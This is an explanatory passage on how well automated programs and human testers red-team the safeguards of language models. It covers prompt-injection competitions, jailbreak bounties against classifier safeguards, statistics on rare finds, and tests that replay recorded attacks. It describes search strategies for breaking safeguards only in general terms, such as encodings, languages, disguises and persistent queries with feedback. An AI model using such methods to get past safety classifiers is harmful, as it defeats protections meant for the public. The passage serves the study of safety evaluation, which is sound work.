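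Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the program, and the other two people did worse than the program. These individual results are much closer to the program's 69% than the human testers' combined 100% is. This suggests that a program of that period was about as good as a dedicated individual, and that the main human advantage was the variety of a large crowd.

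Average human success rates can also mislead. In the same competition, participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without PromptGuard, a filter that screens for injected instructions. Their submissions succeeded 9.3% of the time without the filter and 23.8% of the time with it. A filter that can only block attacks shouldn't make them easier, so the difference probably came from the participants, some of whom may have been more skilled or have learned from earlier attempts. An automated attacker makes such comparisons more reliable because the tester can give it the same instructions and budget in both conditions.

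Wei and colleagues gave their program and human experts the same number of queries. The program found 47 validated vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 12 for the experts working manually. The program searched six categories of failure, such as data leaks and misuse of tools, and used scores from its own detectors to decide which prompts to develop. If the experts didn't see those scores, some of the program's lead came from having feedback on what the test would count.

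Wei and colleagues define coverage as the share of the six categories with at least one prompt above a set score. The program also achieved full coverage, but six successful prompts, one in each category, are enough for that. The 47 vulnerabilities it found are better evidence of breadth, as long as they are really different. Wei and colleagues required variety during the search, and report that without this requirement the prompts collapsed into a few templates.

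The GPT-Red test described earlier is more recent and favours automation even more strongly. But Wallace and colleagues took the human result from attacks that people had already written for a 2025 challenge, while GPT-Red wrote new attacks and could revise them. If the people hadn't practised on the same target, part of the gap would reflect GPT-Red's chance to revise its attacks rather than greater skill.

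These studies measure success on goals that a tester has already chosen, so they can't show whether a person or a program would think of a new kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues glanced through their program's successful attacks and found no new strategies. The program had tried various encodings, languages, formats and disguises, and its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries. A program like this can try known strategies quickly, but someone may still have to supply the ones it lacks.

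### When finds are rare

Successes against strong safeguards are so rare that luck can decide which test finds one. In the human bounty rounds of the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers paper, much uncertainty remained even after hundreds of thousands of queries. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which had to answer more than five of the eight forbidden questions. Their count therefore includes an attack that answered six questions in half the detail but excludes one that answered five perfectly.

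The last column of this table is calculated from their counts:

| Safeguard | High-risk finds | Queries | Finds per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals assume that finds turn up independently and at a constant rate. The chance of seeing $k$ finds when the expected number is $\lambda$ is then

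$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

For the final system, testers recorded one find in 198,000 queries ($k = 1$). The upper limit is 5.6 finds in that many queries, or 28 per million, because an expected number of 5.6 would still produce one find or none about 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which the chance of even one find would be about 2.5%. The true rate could therefore be five times the observed rate or a small fraction of it.

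The final system's rate is about a quarter of the older system's, but its interval overlaps with all the others. The final system received 22% of the two systems' combined 893,000 queries. If both were equally hard to break, the chance that at most one of their 14 finds would fall on it is about 15%. The evidence for the newer designs is stronger when they are taken together. They had eight finds in 993,000 queries, and the chance of so few would be under 5% if they were no better than the older pair.

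Real finds aren't independent, because one person may discover a trick and use it in several reports, so the true uncertainty is larger. The test also changed between rounds. From the two-stage version onwards, the company replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and showed participants sample questions with their rubrics. Better-informed participants should find more, but they may also be better at gaming the rubric. The new questions could also be easier or harder.

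Unlike the 2025 bounty's rules, the new ones gave participants a reason to improve answers that had already passed. Each answer with at least 75% of the detail of an unguarded one raised the reward by 5%.

The results look different when effort is measured in hours instead of queries. The person who broke the final system reported needing 30 hours, but all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours to produce that one discovery. Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 self-reported hours each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These differences suggest that the newer safeguards are harder to break completely, although a single discovery time is weak evidence.

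It is also unclear how much of this testing people did by hand. Participants in the final round averaged about 114 attempts per hour, or one every half-minute, through an interface that programs can also use, so some of them probably used scripts. At its average of about 2,600 trials per hour, Dreadnode's agent could have made the same 198,000 attempts in a little over three days. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't run an automated search on the same questions with the same grader, so we can't tell whether the agent's attempts would have found anything.

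Automation can help testers get past safeguards of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a successful automated attack in February 2026. Outside experts with automated tools also succeeded where bounty participants had not.

Anthropic's public demo of February 2025 shows how much the length of a test can matter. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it over a week, and the four who got past all eight questions did so on the sixth and seventh days. If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that thousands of hours of testing had found nothing.

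The published count of 339 participants apparently includes only those who passed the first question, since the same number appears as the total for that level. It leaves out people who failed there, so the share of all visitors who reached the end was lower than 4 in 339.

The automated test behind the earlier 4.4% figure used 10,000 fixed prompts, so it could not show how persistent people would adapt over a week. The demo participants also had a grader that quickly told them whether an answer was good enough, and the safeguards didn't change while they worked. An adaptive program would have benefited from both. The demo therefore shows the value of a long search with feedback, whether people or programs carry it out.

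### Reusing what people find

In much current testing, people invent attacks and programs repeat them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from 19 public competitions and runs its benchmarks on each new model. The attacks include single messages and conversations. In November 2026, it listed a 1.4% chance that one attempt would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse, and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The test is the same for each model, so a buyer can compare the two figures, unlike results from separate bounties.

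These are rates per attempt, so they say less about a persistent attacker. With 100 independent attempts, a 1.4% chance would become 76%.

A test that repeats old attacks can badly underestimate what a new search would find. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence. Their search program succeeded in 75% of scenarios, and its successes took a median of 58 queries. Recorded attacks make a test highly repeatable, but a developer can pass it by blocking those attacks while leaving the model open to slightly different ones.

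Cunningham and colleagues used recorded attacks in this way to choose between designs for their classifiers. They took about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never appeared in the training data, which made the test harder than one that repeated familiar attacks. They then tested the finished systems with new human attacks. They advise other developers to use automated tests for quick improvements and to repeat human red teaming regularly, because a system can become too closely fitted to a limited set of test cases. People also tested the system around the classifiers and found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, which a test of the classifiers alone would have missed.

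Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, test conversations separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections for jailbreaks and multi-turn jailbreak evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its rate of harmless answers to single messages fell slightly. A developer can see such changes only by giving both models comparable tests, and automated testing makes this much cheaper.

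The results can also lead to changes before release. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests, and that this partly fixed the problem.

Statements about the worst attack are harder to interpret. In its summary of the cyber tests, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. The statement doesn't include the number of attempts or hours, or whether people or programs did the searching. The February 2025 demo showed that two more days of searching can change such a result.
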